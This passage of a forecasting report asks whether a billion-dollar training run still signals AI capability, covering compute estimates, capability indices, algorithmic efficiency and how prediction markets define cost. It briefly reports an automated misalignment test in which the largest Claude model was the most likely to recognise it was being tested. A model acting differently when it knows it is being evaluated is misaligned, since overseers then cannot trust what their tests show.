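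gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, connects the change to a particular model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research coming together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied those two years of ordinary research, and then used its large stock of chips for a few bigger runs. gw calls this the explanation that others need to disprove, and doesn't claim to know that it is right.

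Even in this account, the boundaries between runs are a little less clear after Spud. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that a developer's largest runs take three or four months. That left little time for several full runs in a row, and gw thinks some may have overlapped. OpenAI presumably knows when each run began, but outsiders would struggle to tell this from a chart of releases.

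The objection is therefore right about pretraining, at least within a company. Under the narrowest definition, which counts only the pretraining of a new base model, a training run has a clear start and end. In the invented timeline, that run costs $400 million, less than a third of what the developer eventually spends on training the model.

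## Whether the most expensive run still produces the most capable model

A forecaster who uses a run's cost to predict capability assumes that the most expensive runs tend to produce the best models. For years this was true of OpenAI's GPT series, whose training compute grew about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 was the exception. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and it was clearly the better model despite its smaller training run.

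### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much better it was. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by giving each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4.5's estimated capability was 2.09 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year, so the gap was equivalent to about a year of progress. By the team's rough conversion, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about eight times as long as those GPT-4.5 could complete.

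Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists Epoch AI's scores for five models from 2025 alongside outside estimates of the size of their training runs.

| Model | Release | Estimated size of the run | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About $390 million | 137 |
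| o3 | April 2025 | Less than three times GPT-4's compute | 147 |
| Grok 4, from xAI | July 2025 | About $500 million | 147 |
| Kimi K2, from Moonshot | July 2025 | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, or $4 million at $2 per H100-hour | 140 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less compute than GPT-4.5 | 150 |

Kimi K2 is the most striking case. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that GPT-4.5's pretraining used 100 to 200 times as much compute as Kimi K2's. After allowing for differences in design, the contributor still put GPT-4.5's effective advantage at 70 to 140 times. The uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap, so it is safest to treat the models as level. Kimi K2 came out five months later, and benchmarks may overstate its ability. Even so, if compute were a good guide to capability across companies, a hundredfold difference should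 have produced a large gap.

Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's smaller training run to the returns on reinforcement learning in post-training. After new techniques appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute did. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, as was then typical, tripling pretraining adds 200 units, while tripling post-training adds two. OpenAI could therefore get a similar gain with a hundredth of the extra compute.

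OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also needs practice tasks, which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed RL as far as it could on a smaller model.

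If so, GPT-5 shows that a better method can beat a larger run, but not that a larger run with the same method would have been a waste. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, making a similar point about the whole industry. He wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and that companies would return to it once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

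The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would compound to 56-fold over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute, but it did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

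### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. In September 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would take much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It argued that RL compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute. After that, tripling RL would double the whole training budget, so a developer would have to pay for larger runs again. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips.

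Epoch AI gave two reasons this might not happen. Developers might run short of good pretraining text or RL environments, and a larger model might write training data for a smaller one, which would make it unclear what to count. Epoch AI also thought that any return to the old growth rate might not last long.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the public evidence on this forecast is indirect. One clue is that GPT-6.2 Astra has a pretraining loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test, against 0.876 for GPT-4.5, according to 机器之心. That improvement is about four times as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A much larger pretraining run or better methods could explain it.

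The other clue is a guess about the size of Spud, OpenAI's model from around March 2026. A commenter on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* reasoned from the memory of the machines likely to serve it that Spud uses perhaps 800 billion parameters for each token. If OpenAI trained it on 60 tokens per active parameter, a ratio that Nesov has suggested for Anthropic's models, its pretraining took:

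6 × (8 × 10^11) × (4.8 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The central estimate of GPT-4.5's chip-hours works out to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If these guesses are right, Spud's pretraining was about as large as GPT-4.5's, not counting any RL, and OpenAI may have scaled up further for GPT-6.2. Epoch AI's forecast therefore looks plausible but is unconfirmed.

### Anthropic's disclosure

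Anthropic provided much firmer information on 4 December 2026, when it disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish and Kaplan added that many took considerably less, that some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically guessed too high. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish admitted that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but he thought the issue had become too important to keep quiet about.

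backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the figure covers all of training, including post-training and RL. Even if half of the FLOP went to RL at 10% utilisation, a run just below the line would cost about $350 million. Most of the year's Claude models therefore probably cost well under a billion dollars, unless Anthropic's RL was extremely inefficient.

"Most" allows exceptions, which could be the models that matter here. Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and he thought it probably had for Opus 5.5 too. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less.

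His revised estimate for Opus 4.x depends heavily on his assumptions. He had assumed 650 billion parameters per token and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now suggests 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter as much.

If Nesov has sorted the models correctly, Anthropic's largest runs produced its best models. Fable 5.2, its strongest release, scored 179.4 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, and Opus 5.5 was next with 177.4. But Opus 5.5, released in September, scored higher than Fable 5.1, which belongs to a larger family and scored 174.6 when it came out in August. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of those two cost more.

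Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it placed no limits on its own research. If he is right, AI could keep improving quickly for years without anyone needing a billion-dollar run, and a forecaster who waited for such a run as a sign of progress would miss that improvement.

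However, that is a claim about what is possible, and Anthropic may not intend to work that way. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is 15 times larger than 10^26. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data. A company with worse methods might need a much larger run to reach the same level.

### Pretraining loss against capability

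Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with scores for the finished model. He called the loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. The table gives the figures for the older models, as 机器之心 lists them. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
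| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Sonnets gained more than ten points with no change in loss. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a better base model. Epoch AI's public index, which does not depend on Anthropic's testing, gives the same order, with GPT-4o at 128, GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 147.

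The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 has a weakness for forecasters because the models differ in method as well as size. OpenAI gave only o3 large amounts of reasoning training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer pair for judging size, since neither had that training, and GPT-4.5, the larger run, scored ten points higher. The seven rows therefore contain evidence that size helps and that a change of method can help more.

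Loss and capability have moved together more closely since. These are Anthropic's models from June to November 2026, in order of loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

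Only the August internal model is out of order. Apparently a better base model again goes with a better finished model when one company applies similar post-training to all its models. This gives the case for the milestone only limited support, because Anthropic can lower its loss with better data and methods as well as with more compute. The table doesn't list costs, so it doesn't support a link between cost and capability.

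OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile, because its loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 but its ECI gains have not sped up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they finish. If so, a model with a better base would not always get the full benefit on benchmarks that allow long reasoning. METR offered this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

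### What a fixed sum buys as methods improve

Ho and colleagues also estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. They describe this rate as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion buys 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If training methods became six times as efficient each year for two years, that compute would be equivalent to 36 times as much with today's methods, or about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer who spent $1 billion would then get a model that would cost $36 billion to train today. Matching today's billion-dollar model would cost about $28 million.

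| Efficiency gain per year | Value of a $1 billion run after two years, in today's terms | Cost of matching today's $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $9 billion | $111 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $36 billion | $28 million |
| 10-fold | $100 billion | $10 million |

Cheaper chips add to this. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 1.7-fold in two years, and the figures in the middle row become $63 billion and $16 million.

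The rate is uncertain. The threefold row is close to Nesov's guess for the pretraining methods that became available during 2026, and Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher rate for developers catching up with an existing capability. One reader objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The objection seems right for frontier models, but it also shows why record spending can be a poor guide to capability, since both models came from very large but inefficient runs.

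A related calculation divides recent progress between algorithms and size. Suppose capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency grows sixfold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it did for the largest runs, algorithms account for log 6 ÷ (log 6 + log 5), or 53% of the progress. But most of the leading models grew less than threefold in two and a half years, or at most 1.55-fold a year, which raises the algorithms' share to at least 80%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a range of 60% to 80% and attributes the rest to larger runs and more spending on data.

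A fixed dollar milestone could still be a good target if efficiency improved at a steady and known rate, because a forecaster could correct for it. But the correction is large and depends heavily on the rate. After two years, a $1 billion run would buy about 11 times as much with tenfold annual gains as with threefold annual gains.

### What made Anthropic faster

If larger training runs had caused the recent acceleration in AI, that would be a strong reason to keep the milestone. Anthropic is the best company to examine for this, because METR staff spent eleven weeks inside it from August to October 2026.

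According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of it, in late 2025.

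METR's staff looked at Anthropic's internal data on training compute, among other things. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version is therefore weak evidence about how much larger runs contributed.

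Outsiders have offered other explanations for the same scores. dprkay replotted METR's graph, expecting to find a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then a moderate acceleration as the company used them for its own research. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay says a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data well. On this account, the larger models visibly raised scores when they were introduced, and then raised them indirectly by speeding up Anthropic's research.

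nostalgebraist, another LessWrong writer, suspects that the cause was RL. Epoch AI had found that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled from April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain the first case. Anthropic may simply have scaled up RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

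Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. If we account for the extra R&D compute that a company buys when AI makes its researchers more productive, the share due to AI falls below 50%. A quick calculation with his exponents gives a similar answer. If labour and compute grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

If dprkay is right, the cost of the largest run is a useful indicator of capability. If nostalgebraist is right, it is useful only when the forecaster counts RL as part of the run. Tadepalli's account favours tracking all R&D compute, because it attributes capability gains to experiments. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the public evidence isn't good enough to show which are.

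### Why larger runs may still pay

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Only some of that spending goes to a final run, so his view supports a milestone for total R&D compute more than one for a single run. But there are also good reasons to expect large runs to keep mattering.

Cost and capability can be strongly linked within each method even when they are only weakly linked across all models. For example, if a tenfold increase in cost always adds ten points to a model's score, a new method that achieves the same score for 1/36 of the cost adds 15.6 points at any given cost.

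| Invented model | Method | Cost of the run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | $100 million | 130 |
| B | Old | $1 billion | 140 |
| C | New | $30 million | 140 |
| D | New | $300 million | 150 |

Across the four models, cost explains only about 8% of the variation in scores. The most expensive run produced a model no better than the cheapest one. Size still matters for the developer of model D, since a $3 billion run with the new method would score 160. A forecaster could use cost to compare A with B or C with D, but would need to know each developer's method to compare models across the two pairs.

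Run size may matter more than this example suggests if Davidson is right that many new methods work best in large runs. The best-known case is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing mainly on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, explains that the Transformer's advantage over the earlier LSTM design grows as runs get larger. Another important improvement, a better balance between model size and training data, came only in 2022, perhaps because it made little difference until runs became huge.

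If that is typical, the cost estimates for matching an older model are too low. A developer with $28 million would use the new methods in a small run, where they help less, and might fall well short of a 36-fold gain. It would also be harder to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought asks whether past algorithmic improvement would have looked slower without the build-out of data centres. If so, some of the progress credited to algorithms also required larger runs.

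Larger base models may also be less prone to misaligned behaviour. Kaplan gave scores from an automated test of such behaviour, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores fell steadily from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. He called this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested. If the pattern holds, a developer might pay for a larger pretraining run even when a smaller base model with more RL could reach the same benchmark scores.

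### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be a list of each company's main models, giving the date, the base model, and separate FLOP and chip-hour figures for pretraining and RL. Anyone could then compare those figures with capability scores, first across all models and then among models that use similar methods. Companies have already published the loss and the scores. McCandlish's statement shows that they could publish compute too, although "most models below 10^26" is too coarse for this comparison.

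Such a list still wouldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of method, because companies usually change both at once. Davidson suggests a way to separate them. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be a little more than three times as efficient. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it. The gain at the smaller size is therefore 2.5-fold, and the difference between the two gains is the part that depended on a larger run.

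The same experiment would be informative for RL. A developer could put base models of several sizes through identical RL and see whether the gap between them grows, shrinks or stays the same. Giving GPT-4.5 the same RL as GPT-5 would have been a good test, but Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time and compute to do this.

How precisely models can be ranked also matters. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 of each other on their scale, or a little over four months of progress. They also found that companies specialise. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Which model is most capable may therefore depend on the benchmarks a forecaster picks. A test of the link between cost and capability should measure whether expensive runs produce models near the top, and how far those models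 are ahead of models from cheaper runs.

Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could be an early test of the link between a run's cost and the resulting model's capability. If the run is as large as Nesov guesses, its model should be well ahead of others Anthropic trains with the same methods at the same time. If a much smaller Claude model from the same months scores about as well after similar RL, the link will look weak even within one company.

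## Whether outsiders can tell that a milestone has been passed

Even if a billion-dollar run would be a useful sign of progress, someone has to establish that one has happened, and developers rarely publish what their runs cost. Writers of forecasting questions must therefore choose a definition of cost and a source to settle the answer, and they have chosen different ones.

### How forecasting questions define cost

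*What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, is the most direct attempt to forecast this cost. It asks for the cost of the most expensive run in each of several years, in millions of dollars. It opened in June 2023 and has drawn only 25 forecasters. The first year resolved at $178 million, which was above the forecasters' median of $128 million but within the middle half of their distribution, $60 million to $214 million. The medians for the later years were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion.

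The answer scale puts all costs above $1 billion into a single category. It can date the first billion-dollar run, but it can't distinguish a $1.1 billion run from a $10 billion one. For the final year, even the 25th percentile was $919 million, so the scale cuts off much of the range that forecasters expected.

The $178 million figure is also hard to match with other records. Epoch AI's public list of training costs has no model between $50 million and $500 million, so the figure probably comes from another source, a different pricing method or an older version of the list. A forecaster who predicted Epoch AI's current figures exactly could still have scored badly.

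On Manifold, where people bet play money on events, two markets about billion-dollar runs use very different rules. *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* counted hardware, electricity, staff, data and fine-tuning, provided the spending was new and for the new model. It excluded safety tests, legal fees, licences and fines. The run had to finish in 2024, with most of the spending in that year. Traders gave a 73% chance of no such run.

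These rules leave open whether a cluster bought for the run counts at its full price. By Cottier and colleagues' estimates, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, but the full price of its cluster came within $200 million of the threshold.

Manifold's market for 2026, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, counts only the computing cost of a single model. A company must disclose the cost by the end of the year, or a credible outside source must report it. Epoch AI can also settle the question by combining a disclosed FLOP count with market prices for chips. The market showed a 55% chance, but that number means little because nobody seems to have traded on it.

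Under the 2026 rules, published figures from credible sources count at face value, so an executive's round number could settle whether a milestone has been passed even if no one knows what it included. Such numbers can differ greatly from outside estimates. Cottier and colleagues note that in April 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. The most expensive 2024 release in Epoch AI's list is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counted as part of OpenAI's 2024 spending, comes closer, at about $390 million.

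In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters answered questions about large-scale risks. Question 46 asked how much would be spent on compute in the largest "AI experiment", a broader term than "training run", by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and $60 million among experts.

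The accuracy of those forecasts depends on which model they are scored against. Llama 3.1-405B cost $50 million, which is between the experts' median forecast and the superforecasters'. If GPT-4.5 counts as an experiment from 2024, the experts' median was too low by a factor of more than six and the superforecasters' by a factor of eleven.

Some of the tournament's forecasters doubted that the single experiment would last as a unit of measurement. One team thought models would probably become long-lived, with developers improving them in steps, so by 2050 it might make no sense to speak of a single experiment. Another suggested that total spending could rise while each experiment stayed small, because developers would train separate parts and combine them.

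### One run under different rules

Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* uses another quantity, the depreciated value of the data centres training one model. A hypothetical training run shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 150,000 H100s for 100 days, finishing in December 2026, and announces it in March 2027. The run takes 360 million chip-hours, worth $720 million at $2 each. The developer also spends $180 million on staff and $150 million on new data, for a total of $1.05 billion. The data centre is worth $7.5 billion after depreciation.

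| Question | What counts | Answer for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, for 2026 | The cost of the run | $720 million if the source prices only compute, or above the top of the scale if it uses the total |
| Manifold's 2024 rules, applied to 2026 | New spending on compute, staff and data | Yes, at $1.05 billion |
| Manifold's 2026 market | Compute, disclosed or reported by 31 December | No, because the compute cost too little and the news came too late |
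| Tournament question 46 | Compute in the largest experiment | $720 million |
| Manifold's $100 billion cluster | Value of the data centres | No, at $7.5 billion |

An earlier announcement might not have settled the 2026 market either, because the market's rules don't specify which market price to use. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the run costs $986 million, just short of the milestone. At the advertised rate of $3.53, it costs $1.27 billion.

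Traders on the 2024 market raised other problems. One pointed out that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022 but the public did not know until 2023. A failed run might never become public at all. And if a developer spends a billion dollars on a failed attempt, fixes the errors and starts again, forecasters could reasonably count one run or two.

Some questions about training have already gone unanswered for lack of information. In Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models*, forecasters bet on whether, before 2026, a leading model would use more FLOP in fine-tuning, including RL, than in pretraining. In January 2026 the market's creator couldn't tell, extended the market to the end of the year, and said it would resolve as "N/A" if the answer was still unclear. A Metaculus (2024) question about a 10^26-FLOP model was annulled in January 2025, although forecasters had put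 the chance at 90%.

### How outsiders estimate the cost of a run

An outsider who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, needs only the hourly price of a chip to estimate the cost of the run. Utilisation doesn't matter, because a chip costs the same per hour whether it is computing or idle.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 this way. With every assumption at the middle of its range, the estimated cost is about $390 million. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

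| Assumption changed | Cost at the low end | Cost at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) | $248 million | $620 million |
| Length of the run (90 to 165 days) | $290 million | $531 million |
| Price per chip-hour ($1.50 to $3) | $277 million | $555 million |

The number of chips matters most.

When the chip-hours are unknown, an outsider can estimate a training run's FLOP from the model's parameters and training tokens. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation, but a forecaster still needs that guess to convert FLOP into dollars. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs $112 million at 50% utilisation and $187 million at 30%.

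Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 depended more on the estimated computing time than on the pricing method. Epoch estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost was $490 million. Charging the run for depreciation and electricity instead gave the same result.

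The chip-hours are much less certain, since Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That matches 246 million chip-hours only if the chips ran at about 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is above the typical range, though a lower-precision number format could explain it. A forecaster who started from the FLOP would estimate a cost of $702 million at 40% utilisation and $936 million at 30%.

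If a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute. When Epoch AI tested the method on models it had left out of the fit, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

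For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $90 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate from chips and time. The method also depends on the assumption that compute predicts capability, so its results can't be used as evidence for that link, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from studies of it. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which now include most leading models.

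### Estimates that Anthropic's statements overturned

Anthropic has corrected the record at least once, when it contacted the writer of an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to the correction, which the software developer and AI blogger Simon Willison reproduced, the model did not count as a 10^26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. A 10^26-FLOP run would have cost about $140 million at the rates used in this report.

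Even with the correction, outsiders could estimate the training compute only roughly. Epoch AI converted "a few tens of millions of dollars" into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25 as its estimate. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, partly because Anthropic didn't say how it had calculated the cost.

Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models was also wrong, and he lowered it after Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure. He had inferred it from the prices Anthropic charges customers. A larger model costs more to run, so the price and a plausible profit margin suggest its size, and the size suggests how much text the developer would have trained it on.

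In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov explained that, besides assuming fewer training tokens per parameter, he had changed two other inputs. He now assumes that Anthropic's chips run at perhaps 40% of their limits when serving customers, instead of 60–70%, so the same prices imply a smaller model. He also now assumes that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one.

Nesov's FLOP estimate fell by three-quarters, but his hardware estimate only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now assumes 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit ones. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the estimated cost falls from roughly $210 million to $100 million. The new figure fits Anthropic's statement better, but Nesov chose the assumptions to make it fit, and other combinations would fit too.

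In both cases outsiders had guessed too high. That agrees with Anthropic's own view of outside estimates, but two cases from one company aren't enough to show that estimates for other developers are also too high.

### What Epoch AI's cost series shows

Forecasters rely heavily on Epoch AI. The creator of Manifold's 2026 market names its tracking data as a source of truth, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative uses its estimates alongside developers' statements to settle a question posed in FLOP. Epoch AI's public cost series starts in 2016 and prices each run by the amortised method, in 2023 dollars. These entries set the record or came close to it:

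| Model | Published | Training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million |

Grok 4 is the latest model in the series, which has no models from Anthropic and none from OpenAI after GPT-4. The series therefore leaves out the companies most likely to have spent a billion dollars on a training run since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's data over time, up to July 2026. The chart shows only a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, which suggests that no later model had replaced Grok 4 as the most expensive.

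Epoch AI's growth rates imply that someone should have passed the $1 billion milestone by now. If costs rise 2.4 times a year, as the series page reports, the record of $500 million in July 2025 would reach $1 billion in late April 2026. *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year, which moves the date to late January. The dashboard's figures for language models imply a similar rate of about 3.4, because training compute grows fivefold a year while the compute that chips deliver per dollar grows 1.49 times. But a trend can't show that a run took place, and the series has no 2026 models to check it against.

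The individual entries are too uncertain to settle a close case. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that records labelled "Confident" should be accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" ones within ten and "Speculative" ones within about thirty. If a cost estimate of $500 million is only as accurate as a "Confident" record, the true cost could be anywhere from about $170 million to $1.5 billion. An estimate would have to be below about $330 million or above $3 billion to put the run clearly on one side of the $1 billion milestone. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so the compute may be better known than the label suggests. Any error in the price per chip-hour adds to the uncertainty in the cost.

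The cost of Google's runs is also hard to estimate because Google doesn't sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost $2,203 to manufacture and that an equivalent GPU would have sold for $12,119. They used a middle value of $5,176, which helps explain why Gemini 1.0 Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4 despite using more than twice the compute. A run could cost a billion dollars at the prices Google's cloud customers pay but cost the company far less.

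Inflation also matters a little, because Manifold's 2024 market used nominal dollars and Epoch AI's series uses 2023 dollars. With inflation at 3% a year, a run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would appear in the series at about $915 million.

### What companies have to reveal

Company filings give totals for a quarter or a year. They can show that a small developer has not passed the milestone, because a run can't cost more than the company's total spending on computing. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in one year, and Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute in 2023, so neither can have paid for a billion-dollar run in that time. The leading companies now spend too much for this test to work. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which could have included several such runs or none.

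Large technology groups reveal less. A trader on Manifold's 2024 market found that Google's accounts split expenses into only four broad categories. Google had moved its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, from one category to another, and the trader guessed from the size of the change that the laboratory had cost $3–5 billion in 2023. Even if the guess is right, that figure includes salaries and every project at the laboratory, so it doesn't show what a single training run cost.

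Evaluators working inside a company can see much more. METR's staff saw Anthropic's data on training compute in 2026, although they were studying the pace of progress and Anthropic redacted much of their evidence. Evaluators with this access could still help forecasters by confirming that a run had cost more than $1 billion under a stated definition, without publishing the amount or the number of chips. That would be enough to settle a yes-or-no question, though the company would have to agree to the disclosure.

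Legal duties do little to help outsiders tell whether a training run has passed the milestone, because European, Californian and New York lawmakers now set their compute thresholds in FLOP rather than dollars. A model can exceed a legal threshold without reaching the milestone. Epoch AI estimates that a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, far below the milestone. Even an exact FLOP count would leave the cost uncertain unless the developer also gave details of its reinforcement learning.

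Outsiders can estimate a run's cost most accurately when the developer publishes the number of chip-hours it used. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI have done this, but their runs cost less than a hundredth of the milestone amount.

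## How forecasters have redefined the milestone

Forecasters who can't establish what a training run cost can ask about another measure instead. Some alternatives predate this problem. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* opened in January 2021, more than two years before the same site's question on the most expensive run. Other measures came after developers changed how they build models. In 2026 Denain and Wu compared final runs with all R&D compute, and that November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss. None of these has replaced the dollar question. Manifold's market for 2026 still depends on the computing cost of a single model.

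### Training FLOP

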